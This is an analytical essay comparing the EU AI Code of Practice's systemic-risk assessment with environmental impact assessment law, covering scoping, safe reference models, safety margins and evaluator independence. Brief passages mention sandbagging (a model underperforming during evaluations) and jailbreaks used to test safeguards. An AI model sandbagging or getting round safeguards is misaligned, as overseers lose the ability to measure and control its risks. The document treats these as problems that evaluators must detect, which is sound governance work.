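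A more promising reply is that some risks to fundamental rights pass the drafters' test. CDT cites research that found larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better. If the most advanced models discriminate more than their predecessors, or in ways that are harder to detect, the risk could be specific to them under the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

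Some critics of the third draft wanted a longer compulsory list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment from a company that hosts openly available models, instead objected that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It argued that companies should concentrate on more immediate concerns.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must now include fundamental rights in their open search, and the listed sources of risk include discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause serious, persistent infringements of rights. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks outside the four on that list.

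### An authority's opinion or a general list

A scoping opinion comes from a public authority that has no financial interest in keeping the report short. The authority can tailor the opinion to the case, so that the report includes bird counts for the wetland and the agency does not pay for irrelevant studies. But the authority starts from the developer's own description of the project, needs enough expertise to question it, and may never be asked for an opinion.

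The Code's fixed list is the same for every Signatory, so each knows in advance what it must examine. The list is particularly useful for catastrophes that have not happened yet, which a company under pressure to release a model could easily dismiss as speculative. But a list can become outdated, and it does not reflect differences between models. The open search is meant to fill these gaps with the provider's own knowledge, which is usually better than any regulator's. However, the provider also has a commercial reason to conclude that its model poses no risks beyond the four on the list.

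Even without a scoping opinion, an environmental developer has less freedom than a Signatory. Article 3 lists the factors, and the developer can leave one out only if the project is unlikely to affect it significantly. A Signatory can also leave out a significant harm because weaker models cause it too. An omission may be hard to catch later. CDT noted that, under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

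Case-by-case scoping would be feasible for AI if the number of providers stayed small. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 would have these obligations. A shortage of expertise is the greater constraint, and the drafters supported a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

The Code already requires a Signatory to take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel when it compiles its list. The AI Office could therefore write to a provider before testing begins, set out the evidence on chatbots and mental health, and ask it to examine that risk. The provider would have to consider the letter but would not have to base its assessment on it, whereas the road agency must base its assessment on the scoping opinion.

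## The baseline scenario and the safe reference model

A project's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, so assessors can state an effect only against a baseline. Suppose the wetland beside the planned motorway has 200 breeding pairs of lapwings, and ecologists expect 110 pairs ten years after the road opens. Compared with today's count, the loss is 90 pairs. But if the wetland is drying out and would have supported only 150 pairs by then without the road, the road causes a loss of 40. If the wetland is instead recovering from old pollution and would have supported 240, the road causes a loss of 130, and a comparison with today's count understates the loss by almost a third.

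### Building an environmental baseline

The baseline scenario in an EIA report therefore covers both the present and the likely future without the project. Under Annex IV of the European Union's EIA Directive, the outline of that future only has to cover "natural changes", as far as the developer can assess them with reasonable effort from the available information and science. On a literal reading, the outline includes the drying of the wetland but not a housing estate planned next door. The directive deals with neighbouring projects separately, as cumulative effects.

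The road agency would normally start with existing records, which public authorities must share where necessary. Its ecologists would fill the gaps with surveys in the seasons when each species is present, and project the trends into the years when the road would be in use. They also have to choose the survey area carefully, because a count confined to the road corridor would miss the effects of activities farther away. Tyack, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, warn that distant human activities can harm a population by affecting the species it interacts with.

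American assessors evaluate a proposal's effects against a similar baseline, called the "no-action alternative". The US government handbook on the National Environmental Policy Act, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, requires this alternative. The EU directive instead includes the future without the project in the baseline, separately from the developer's duty to describe reasonable alternatives.

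### Shifting baselines and cumulative effects

Each new assessment starts from the environment that earlier projects have left. If a port and a retail park have already taken half of a wetland, the next developer's baseline is the remaining half, and the earlier loss no longer counts as an effect of any project.

People make a similar mistake when they accept a degraded environment as normal, which ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome. Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* and concluded that the syndrome is widespread. Younger people tended to have lower baselines for climate change, resource depletion, biodiversity loss and pollution. These studies concern perceptions, so they do not show how often professional assessors make the mistake.

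*National Climate Change Risk Assessments to inform adaptation policy priorities* applies the idea to official assessments that governments repeat over time. A present-day baseline is incomplete because the present usually already includes some damage, part of which has yet to show. Some species, for example, survive for a while in habitat that can no longer support them. The paper proposes also judging risks against sustainability objectives, but acknowledges that scientists still disagree about how to define a healthy reference state. Annex IV contains a modest version of this remedy. The developer's description of effects should take account of EU and national environmental objectives, so a government target of 300 lapwing pairs would be relevant even if the wetland now has only 200.

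Cumulative effects pose a related problem. Nelson (2019) notes that proverbs about small harms adding up, such as the straw that breaks the camel's back, each imply a view of the baseline. The effect of one more straw depends on the load already there. The directive therefore requires the EIA report to cover the combined effects of the project and "other existing and/or approved projects". The US definition that Tyack and colleagues quote also includes reasonably foreseeable future actions. An American assessment might therefore include the housing estate next to the wetland before the estate had permission, but the text of the EU directive does not clearly require the agency to include it.

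The American record suggests that a legal duty to consider cumulative effects does not ensure good analysis. Senner, Colonell and colleagues describe the cumulative-effects sections of most early US assessments as brief and usually "non-specific and conjectural". According to *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, incremental impacts caused much of the unwanted environmental change that continued despite better federal decisions.

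Part of the difficulty is scientific. Tyack and colleagues argue that neither theory nor data are good enough to meet the legal demands, partly because different pressures interact. For example, an animal short of food burns fat, which may release toxic chemicals stored there years earlier. An assessor who studied food and pollution separately could miss the combined harm. Tyack and colleagues would start from the wildlife population and estimate the total risk it faces from all pressures, rather than estimate the risk added by one proposed activity.

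### What counts as a safe reference model

The comparison that can reduce a Signatory's duties under Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is between a new model and an older one. The Code does not require a Signatory to describe the world without its model, though some evaluation methods do compare outcomes with and without a model. In a human uplift study, for example, researchers test whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model's help.

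The Signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for lighter duties on cyber offence but not on biological weapons. The comparison also applies to individual versions of a model, so a result for a heavily safeguarded chatbot does not automatically cover a version with fewer safeguards.

The older model can serve as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

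- It was on the market before the publication of the Code in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The Signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the Signatory's own models. Another company's model can also qualify if the Signatory has all the information it would need to assess that model fully, including the parameters.
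- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore meet the first condition without any assessment under the Code. This gave Signatories something to compare new models with when the Code was new. Wide use of a model also provides some evidence about its safety, but a year or two without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. The absence of grounds for concern is also weak evidence if nobody has looked for them.

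### What counts as similarly safe or safer

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after identifying the new model's risks, the Signatory must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for how the harm could occur. Second, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Third, the Signatory must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, or have any other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

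The benchmark condition has an exception for minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The Signatory must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error.

A model that qualifies is free of several duties:

| Duty | What the status removes |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Testing by independent external evaluators for the risk in question |
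| Access after release | Free access for such evaluators for that risk, including to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Six-monthly updates | Regular updates of the Model Report, which otherwise apply to a Signatory's most capable models; the model must qualify for every identified risk |
| Public summary | Publication of a summary of the Model Report, and of the Framework if all the Signatory's models qualify |

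For the public summary, the Code does not specify whether the model must qualify for every risk. The model should have to, because otherwise a favourable comparison on cyber offence could leave the findings on biological weapons unpublished.

The Signatory must still assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies both the choice of reference model and the claim that the new model is similarly safe. So the status mainly removes checks by outsiders, who might have tested that claim.

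There is a good case for some relief, because outside evaluators would learn little by repeating every test on each smaller, cheaper or slightly updated model. The status is most useful for these models, since a company's next flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor and so not qualify.

### When a reference model loses its status

A model can lose its reference status when new evidence emerges. Suppose criminals use an old reference model to break into hospital networks, and the attack gives the Signatory reasonable grounds to think that the model's cyber risk is unacceptable. The model then no longer counts as a safe reference for that risk. The Signatory has six months to find another safe reference model for any newer model that relied on the old one, or to apply all the Code's requirements to the newer model and complete the skipped parts of its assessment.

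The six-month rule does not by itself take the newer model off the market, but other duties may require faster action. A serious incident involving a similar model is a ground for updating the Model Report within a reasonable time. If the newer model's own risks are no longer acceptable, the Signatory must restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

The Code does not specify what happens if a third model used the second as its safe reference model. The Signatory might treat the second and third models as affected immediately, or it might start the third model's six months only after deciding that the second can no longer serve as a reference.

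### How small increases can add up

Because the Signatory chooses the reference model, a series of small increases could add up to a large one. Consider a benchmark of 600 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. Model A solves 240 of them, or 40%, passes a full assessment with outside evaluators, and becomes a reference model. If the tasks are a random sample of the tasks that attackers might attempt, the standard error of A's score, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is:

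√(0.4 × 0.6 / 600) = 0.02, or two percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such models is larger, at about 2.8 points. The company therefore treats a rise of two points as negligible. It releases six more models, each time using the previous release as the reference.

| Model | Score | Rise over previous model | Rise over Model A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | – | – |
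| B | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |
| E | 48% | 2 points | 8 points |
| F | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |
| G | 52% | 2 points | 12 points |

Each step could be due to chance, but the total rise is more than four standard errors. Model G solves 312 tasks, 30% more than Model A. If the company had compared every model directly with Model A, the gap would have been hard to dismiss by the time it reached Model D.

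The risk may also grow faster than the score. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model completes five independent tasks, and the model's chance of completing each one equals its benchmark score. Model A would succeed in about 1.0% of attempts (0.4^5) and Model G in about 3.8% (0.52^5).

### Whether the Code prevents the drift

The safety margin could prevent this series, depending on how Signatories apply it. If a new model has to score clearly below its reference model, Model B fails and the series never starts. If the margin only means measuring each score carefully, B can pass, and so can every later model. The Code gives no figure or method for the margin, and it does not explain how a wide margin fits with permission to ignore a negligible difference.

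The bar on material increases is less likely to help, because it applies to the same pair of models. The company asks whether G is materially riskier than F, and Appendix 2 does not tell it to compare G with A. In the five-task example, the chance of success rises from 3.1% to 3.8%, which the company might call minor.

A stricter reading of the reference-model conditions would offer better protection. A reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. When a model loses its lighter treatment, the Code requires the Signatory to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that a model given lighter treatment has not completed it. Model B skipped outside evaluation, so on this reading it cannot be a reference model. The company would have to compare C and all later models with A, or have a newer model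 fully assessed.

A company could reply that B completed every part that applied to it. The AI Office could settle the point by issuing guidance, which Signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the Code.

The risk tiers in a Signatory's Framework provide another limit. If a higher cyber tier starts at 50%, Model F reaches it no matter how small the increase from Model E. This takes into account the total risk as well as the latest increase, as Tyack and colleagues recommend for wildlife. But scores can still drift upwards within a tier.

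The EIA Directive has a more explicit rule for projects that developers expand in stages. Annex II covers changes and extensions to authorised projects that may have significant adverse effects. In a case-by-case screening, the authority must consider the size and design of the "whole project", not only the newest part.

### A world without the project or a product already accepted

The two comparisons differ mainly in how they treat what is already there. Suppose a company wants to open a quarry beside an existing one. Under the EIA Directive, its report must consider the dust from both quarries together. If the directive worked like Appendix 2, the company could qualify for lighter duties by showing that its quarry would produce no more dust than the existing one.

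That logic does make sense for some AI risks. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Similarly, a second model with the same hacking ability may add little risk if attackers can already use the first.

Using a safe reference model makes less sense where risk grows with the number of models or users. If each of ten models independently had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 9.6%, even though every model was as safe as the others. Elsewhere in its assessment, a Signatory can consider how many users its model has and how the model interacts with other AI models, but Appendix 2 does not require it to add up the risks from all models on the market.

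A baseline without the new model would also have a weakness, because a provider could argue that its release changes nothing if competitors will soon release equally capable models. Every competitor could make the same argument, whereas a road agency can rarely claim that someone else would build its motorway. The directive's approach to cumulative effects suggests that providers could instead report the combined risk from their new model and those already on the market, without using predictions about future competitors to excuse their own release.

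## What goes into the report and how risk is judged acceptable

Once a Signatory knows which risks to assess, it has to determine how serious each one is and decide whether the risk is low enough to release the model. Its Model Report contains both the evidence and its case for release, whereas an EIA report contains only the evidence, because a public authority decides whether the project may proceed.

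### From a scenario to an estimate

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company begins assessing the risk of cyber offence by developing scenarios (Measure 2.2). In one of them, criminal groups with little technical skill use the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

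The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model (Measure 3.1). It might study past attacks on hospitals, look at what competitors' models can already do and interview hospital security staff. This information shapes the model evaluations (Measure 3.2), which must be at least state of the art. The company could have the model attack a replica of a hospital network, or run a human uplift study with novices. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers might find abilities they did not expect.

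The company then carries out risk modelling (Measure 3.3), tracing the steps that lead from the model to the harm. The criminals have to find a flaw, enter the network, reach the patient records and encrypt them. The model may help them a great deal with finding the flaw but hardly at all with encrypting the records.

Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). Suppose such groups make 200 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed without the model. The tests suggest that 4% would succeed with it, and a successful attack costs €5 million on average. If every group used the model:

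extra damage = 200 × (0.04 − 0.01) × €5 million = €30 million a year

If safeguards block the model's help in 80% of attempts, only 40 attempts benefit from it and the extra damage falls to €6 million.

The Code allows a company to give a range, or a label such as "moderate", instead of figures like these. But the label depends on similar assumptions about the number of attackers and their chances of success, and a reader cannot check those assumptions unless the company writes them down.

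### What the tests have to show

The 4% in this estimate is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. The Code's examples include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and reading the records of what the model did. A reader of those records might find that the model "broke in" only because someone had left a password in the test files. Sample size matters because a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If 50 novices each make one attempt with the model and two succeed, the observed success rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. At 14%, the extra damage before safeguards would be €130 million.

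External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A replica of a hospital network without security staff is easier to attack than the real one, while a ten-minute time limit makes the test harder than real life. The company can support its case by documenting such differences and testing in varied environments. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

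The tests must also bring out the model's full capabilities, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, testers have to match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the tools users are likely to have. If criminals would connect the model to hacking software and let it run all night, a test in a simple chat window would underestimate the risk. Testers also have to minimise the chance of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during an evaluation.

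Refusals complicate the measurement. Suppose the model solves 240 tasks on a 600-task cyber benchmark, fails 240 and refuses to attempt the other 120. Its score depends on how the company treats the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---:|
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 60% |

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious option because it risks overstating what the model can do rather than understating it. Martino Lena calls it defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer, and that OpenAI's document does not distinguish it from a technical decision. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would remove much of the ambiguity.

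Under Appendix 3.3, the more the company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. In the hospital example, the fall from €30 million to €6 million comes entirely from blocking 80% of attempts. Testers should therefore try to defeat the safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them) and by retraining the model. The company also has to consider whether the safeguards will weaken over time.

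### How much public benchmarks cover

Developers often report their models' scores on public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The researchers reviewed the documentation of five large developers, selected five benchmarks from it and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They then used a language model to sort all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the results.

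On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Another 31.2% tested for unreliable performance, and only about 7% tested for anything else. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

These figures describe the general benchmarks of mid-2025. Almost 60% of the questions came from one broad knowledge test, MMLU. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks, and their six benchmarks did not include SecureBio, a specialised test that OpenAI and Anthropic already used. The zeros therefore support the paper's conclusion that public benchmarks are not enough on their own, but not the stronger claim that companies never tested for loss of control.

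A later project started from the Code's four specified risks and looked for tests that fit them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. For each item, a model answers the original, four reworded versions and one simulated workplace scenario with documents, a conversation history and pressure to complete a task. The original does not count towards the score, because the model may have seen it in training.

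Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. In the published overview, the scores for cyber offence are 73.3 for Anthropic, 71.2 for xAI, 67.9 for OpenAI, 52.3 for Google and 10.2 for Mistral. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst answer to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. If a model answered safely 80% of the time and its five answers were independent, all five would be safe only 33% of the time (0.8^5). The worst case is still informative because a criminal who is refused can rephrase the request. The rewriting also introduces some error. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled rewritten items still tested the original harm, and the share was lowest for harmful manipulation.

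For the Code's purposes, the main limitation is that the index mostly measures how a model behaves when someone makes a harmful request. A model that refuses every hacking request scores well, even if it could do enormous damage once someone removed its safeguards. The index lets users factor in general capability, using this formula:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. With equal weights, a model with a safety score of 73 and a capability score of 60 gets a combined score of 54, while a less safe but much weaker model, with scores of 50 and 20, gets 63. This reverses their ranking by safety score alone, but general capability is still a rough proxy for skill at breaking into networks.

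Outsiders can therefore use the index to compare models and see which tests a rating is based on, but not to determine whether a model has reached a particular cyber tier in its developer's Framework.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 requires those tiers for each of the four specified risks. A tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although the company can add other metrics such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may use other criteria for risks it finds through its open search if tiers are unsuitable.

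The company in the example might define three cyber tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a skilled attacker work faster | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Enable novices to break into a poorly defended network | Safeguards that withstand expert attempts to defeat them |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended network without human help | Access for vetted users only |

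The company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. These estimates give the company and the AI Office some warning that stronger safeguards will be needed.

Reaching a tier does not in itself make the risk unacceptable. Suppose the new model is in tier 2, where the Framework's limit is €20 million of extra expected damage a year. The central estimate of €6 million is well below that limit, but the company must also apply a safety margin that reflects uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model's capabilities might improve after the tests, the testers might have missed some capabilities, or users might find a way around the safeguards.

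| Assumption | Success rate with the model | Attempts the model helps | Extra damage a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central estimate | 4% | 40 | €6 million |
| Tests found only half the true success rate | 8% | 40 | €14 million |
| Safeguards block only half of attempts | 4% | 100 | €15 million |
| Both errors | 8% | 100 | €35 million |

Either error alone leaves the damage below the limit, but both together take it far above the limit. A company that required its central estimate to be below half the limit would release the model, whereas one that required its most pessimistic estimate to be below the limit would not. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk.

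Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with further development, use or release of the model only if each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The Code does not explain how to combine estimates of different risks, such as cyber and biological ones, to judge the overall risk. The company must also act in advance if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

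### The contents of the two reports

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what the company then gives the AI Office. The European Union's EIA Directive lists the contents of an EIA report in Article 5(1) and Annex IV.

| Measure | Model Report | Nearest part of the EIA report |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, capabilities, uses and versions; the principles and standing instructions meant to guide its behaviour | The project's location, design and operation, with estimated quantities of emissions and waste |
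| 7.2 | Reasons for proceeding, safety margins and how the company made the decision | Main reasons for the chosen option |
| 7.3 | Risk identification, modelling and estimates; all relevant test results; safeguards and their limits; plans for the next six months | Baseline scenario, likely significant effects, forecasting methods, uncertainties, and measures to reduce harm |
| 7.4 | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | A list of sources |
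| 7.5 | Developments that materially change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training method | No close equivalent |

Measure 7.2 requires the company to state in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. In the hospital example, the company might write that its justification fails if users can get past the safeguards in more than half of attempts. If that happens, it has to update the report. An EIA report must disclose its main uncertainties, but the developer does not have to say which findings would undermine the case for the project.

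For every relevant evaluation, the company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples can miss a software fault. If a fault spoiled 20% of the test runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run about 67% of the time. If it spoiled 5% of runs, the chance would be only 23%, and the Office would need 45 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing a spoiled run.

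The six-month plans cover how the company intends to develop the model further, how later models may differ in capability, and which safeguards it intends to add. A road agency has to describe how its motorway will be built and operated, but it does not have to disclose its next project. Such plans are more useful to the AI Office because a model can change substantially within months.

Measure 7.3 also requires comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. In the hospital scenario, these are €6 million and €30 million. A large gap means that the safeguards deserve most of the AI Office's attention.

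The Model Report has no counterpart to the EIA report's comparison with reasonable alternatives or its non-technical summary, though signatories sometimes have to publish a summarised version of the Model Report.

An EIA report covers a project's positive environmental effects as well as its negative ones. The Code does not require a Signatory to describe its model's benefits, and the Code's acceptance test concerns only risk.

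### Who decides what is acceptable

The EIA Directive itself has no test that a project must pass, such as a limit on a road's noise or on the number of lapwings lost. Other EU laws set environmental quality standards for some of these effects. Once the authority has taken the assessment into account, it can weigh the damage to the wetland against shorter journeys and quieter villages.

The Code has such a test, and as written it is stricter. A Signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must not proceed, however useful or profitable the model would be. But the Signatory writes the test and decides whether its own model has passed. Suppose two companies develop identical models and both estimate the extra damage at €6 million a year. The company that set its limit at €20 million can release its model, while the one that set its limit at €5 million cannot, although the danger to hospitals is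 the same.

The case for letting companies write the criteria is that they know their models best and that a legal limit could become outdated within months. Many of the practices involved also began in the companies. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading developers already did or had promised to do. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. This suggests that the Code is workable, but it does not show that the limits companies choose are low enough. Companies may set them too high because they earn the revenue from a release while hospitals and patients bear most of the risk.

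The Code requires a Signatory to justify its criteria in the Framework, which must be at least state of the art, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If the company later raises its limit from €20 million to €40 million, it must record how and why it made the change and send the Office the updated Framework. The Code does not require the Office to approve the new limit before the company uses it.

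Companies' criteria are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers one possible basis for comparison. It assesses companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

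Martino Lena argues that better science and more evaluators will not settle the matter, because evaluators would still grade models against standards the companies had set. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where companies have to make value judgements. Companies would make their own decision at each point and explain it. The two companies in the example could keep their different limits, but the AI Office could see that one accepted four times as much damage as the other and ask it why.

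## Who carries out and checks the assessment

The road agency and the AI company each write the report on their own project. This is useful because a developer who finds a problem can still change the design. But the quality of the report then depends on whom the developer chooses to do the work and on who checks it.

### Competent experts

Article 5(3)(a) of the EIA Directive requires the developer to ensure that "competent experts" prepare the report. The directive does not define competence or require the experts to be independent of the developer, so the road agency could use its own ecologists. More often, a developer hires a consultancy, which brings in specialists on noise, groundwater or birds and combines their findings. The developer chooses the firm, pays it and usually comments on drafts.

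A consultant can favour the client without falsifying anything. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the wetland would dry out even without the road, the consultant can choose a baseline in which it does, which makes the road's effect on lapwings look much smaller.

The European Commission's 2012 reform proposal would have required at least one of two safeguards. Either accredited and technically competent experts would prepare the report for the developer, or the authority would have such experts, or a committee of national experts, verify it. Member States would have set the rules for licensing and disqualifying experts. Experts who had helped the authority decide what the report should cover would have been barred from writing it for the developer.

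The 2014 text requires only that the people who prepare the report be competent. It dropped accreditation, the option of outside verification and the ban on working for both the developer and the authority, and relies instead on the authority having enough expertise to examine the report. The directive's rule on conflicts of interest applies to the authority, not to the developer's consultants.

Some governments go further and license EIA experts. Flanders does this by discipline, such as water or noise. In the Czech Republic, the environment ministry authorises individuals to write EIA documentation. A second authorised person, who had no part in writing it, then gives an opinion on it. The authority hires this second expert and the developer pays. In the UK, a professional institute runs a voluntary quality mark for firms.

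A licence shows that an expert is qualified, and the threat of losing it may discourage gross misconduct, but licensing does not change who hires the expert. In the Czech system, however, the authority hires the expert who writes the second opinion.

### What happens when the client chooses the checker

The best evidence on this point comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published the results in 2013. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%.

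For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much difference it made that factories no longer chose their auditors. It also does not show that European consultants falsify their reports. A forecast of lapwing numbers in ten years cannot be checked the next day, as an auditor's reading can, so a consultant has more room for judgement and bias is harder to prove.

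Research on the consultants is mostly qualitative. In a 2016 study, Mari Kågström describes Swedish consultants as working between the "best" assessment and one that is "good enough". For the motorway, a consultant is more likely to accept a single season of bird counts because the client's budget is tight than to invent data.

### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent foundation whose role is set by Dutch law, has been the country's standing reviewer since the 1980s. For each case, it forms a working group of a chair, a secretary and specialists from a large pool of outside experts, excluding anyone involved in the project.

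The group checks whether the report contains the information essential to the decision. For the motorway, it might find that a single season of counts is not enough to support the forecast for lapwings, and advise the authority to have the missing data collected before deciding. The commission publishes its advice. It does not say whether the road should be built, so both supporters and opponents of a project can accept its findings more easily.

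The authority requests the review, so the commission does not need the road agency's goodwill to get more work. Because the commission sees many reports, it can recognise an unusually optimistic forecast, but it works mainly from the documents and does not repeat the surveys. Since January 2024, Dutch law has required the commission's advice on assessments of government plans. For individual projects, the authority decides whether to ask for it, so the projects that most need a review may go without one if the authority is keen to see them built.

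### Who tests an AI model

Under the Code, the company's own staff can carry out most of the assessment. Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific about their competence than the EIA Directive is about its experts. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests three ways to show this:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience
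- having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of directly relevant work

The team also needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. It must have enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineers to find software faults that make the model look less capable than it is. The team also needs enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

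The Code offers some protection against pressure inside the company. It presumes that a Signatory has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also in charge of research or products. Small companies have a lighter version of this rule.

Appendix 3.5 requires tests by qualified independent external evaluators, in addition to the internal ones. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and the ability to handle information securely. The company must give them the same kinds of access, time and resources as its own team. It must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass those tests.

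A Signatory can do without outside evaluators only if its model compares well with a safe reference model, or if it looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the company then allows 20 business days for testing, the two steps take eight weeks, plus the time needed to choose an evaluator and agree a contract.

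### When no evaluator is found

A company that fails to find an evaluator can still release its model, but it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty to add.

If the company in the hospital example finds no outside evaluator and doubles its €6 million estimate to be safe, the result is €12 million. This is below its limit of €20 million, so the model can go on sale. If the original estimate had been €12 million, the doubled figure of €24 million would have exceeded the limit.

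The company has to correct for mistakes it does not know about. If its staff missed half of the model's ability and overrated the safeguards, the true figure in that example was €35 million. An outside team might have found these mistakes, but a multiplier chosen by the same staff would be large enough only by luck.

There is still a case for the exception. Few organisations can test for biological or loss-of-control risks, so under a strict rule a shortage of evaluators, or one evaluator's refusal, could hold up every release. The company must also justify the absence of outside evaluators in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask how widely the company advertised and why it turned applicants down. However, Appendix 3.5 does not require the company to delay the release until those questions are resolved.

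### What makes a paid evaluator independent

The Code defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free to reach its conclusions without the Signatory's control, protected by measures such as contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

This definition does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator. A testing firm that earns 3% of its income from a developer is probably not financially dependent on it, and one that earns 80% almost certainly is, but the Code sets no threshold between them. It also lets the Signatory choose the evaluator, with no official register, random assignment or required rotation. Independence therefore depends on how the parties apply the definition and on the terms of their contract on access, payment and publication.

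Publishing outside evaluators' findings matters most when the findings are bad. The Code requires the Model Report to include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and lets them keep control over publishing their findings. Evaluators given free access after release have clearer protection, because the company may not retaliate against them for publishing if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 does not repeat these terms for tests before release, so an evaluator has to negotiate them.

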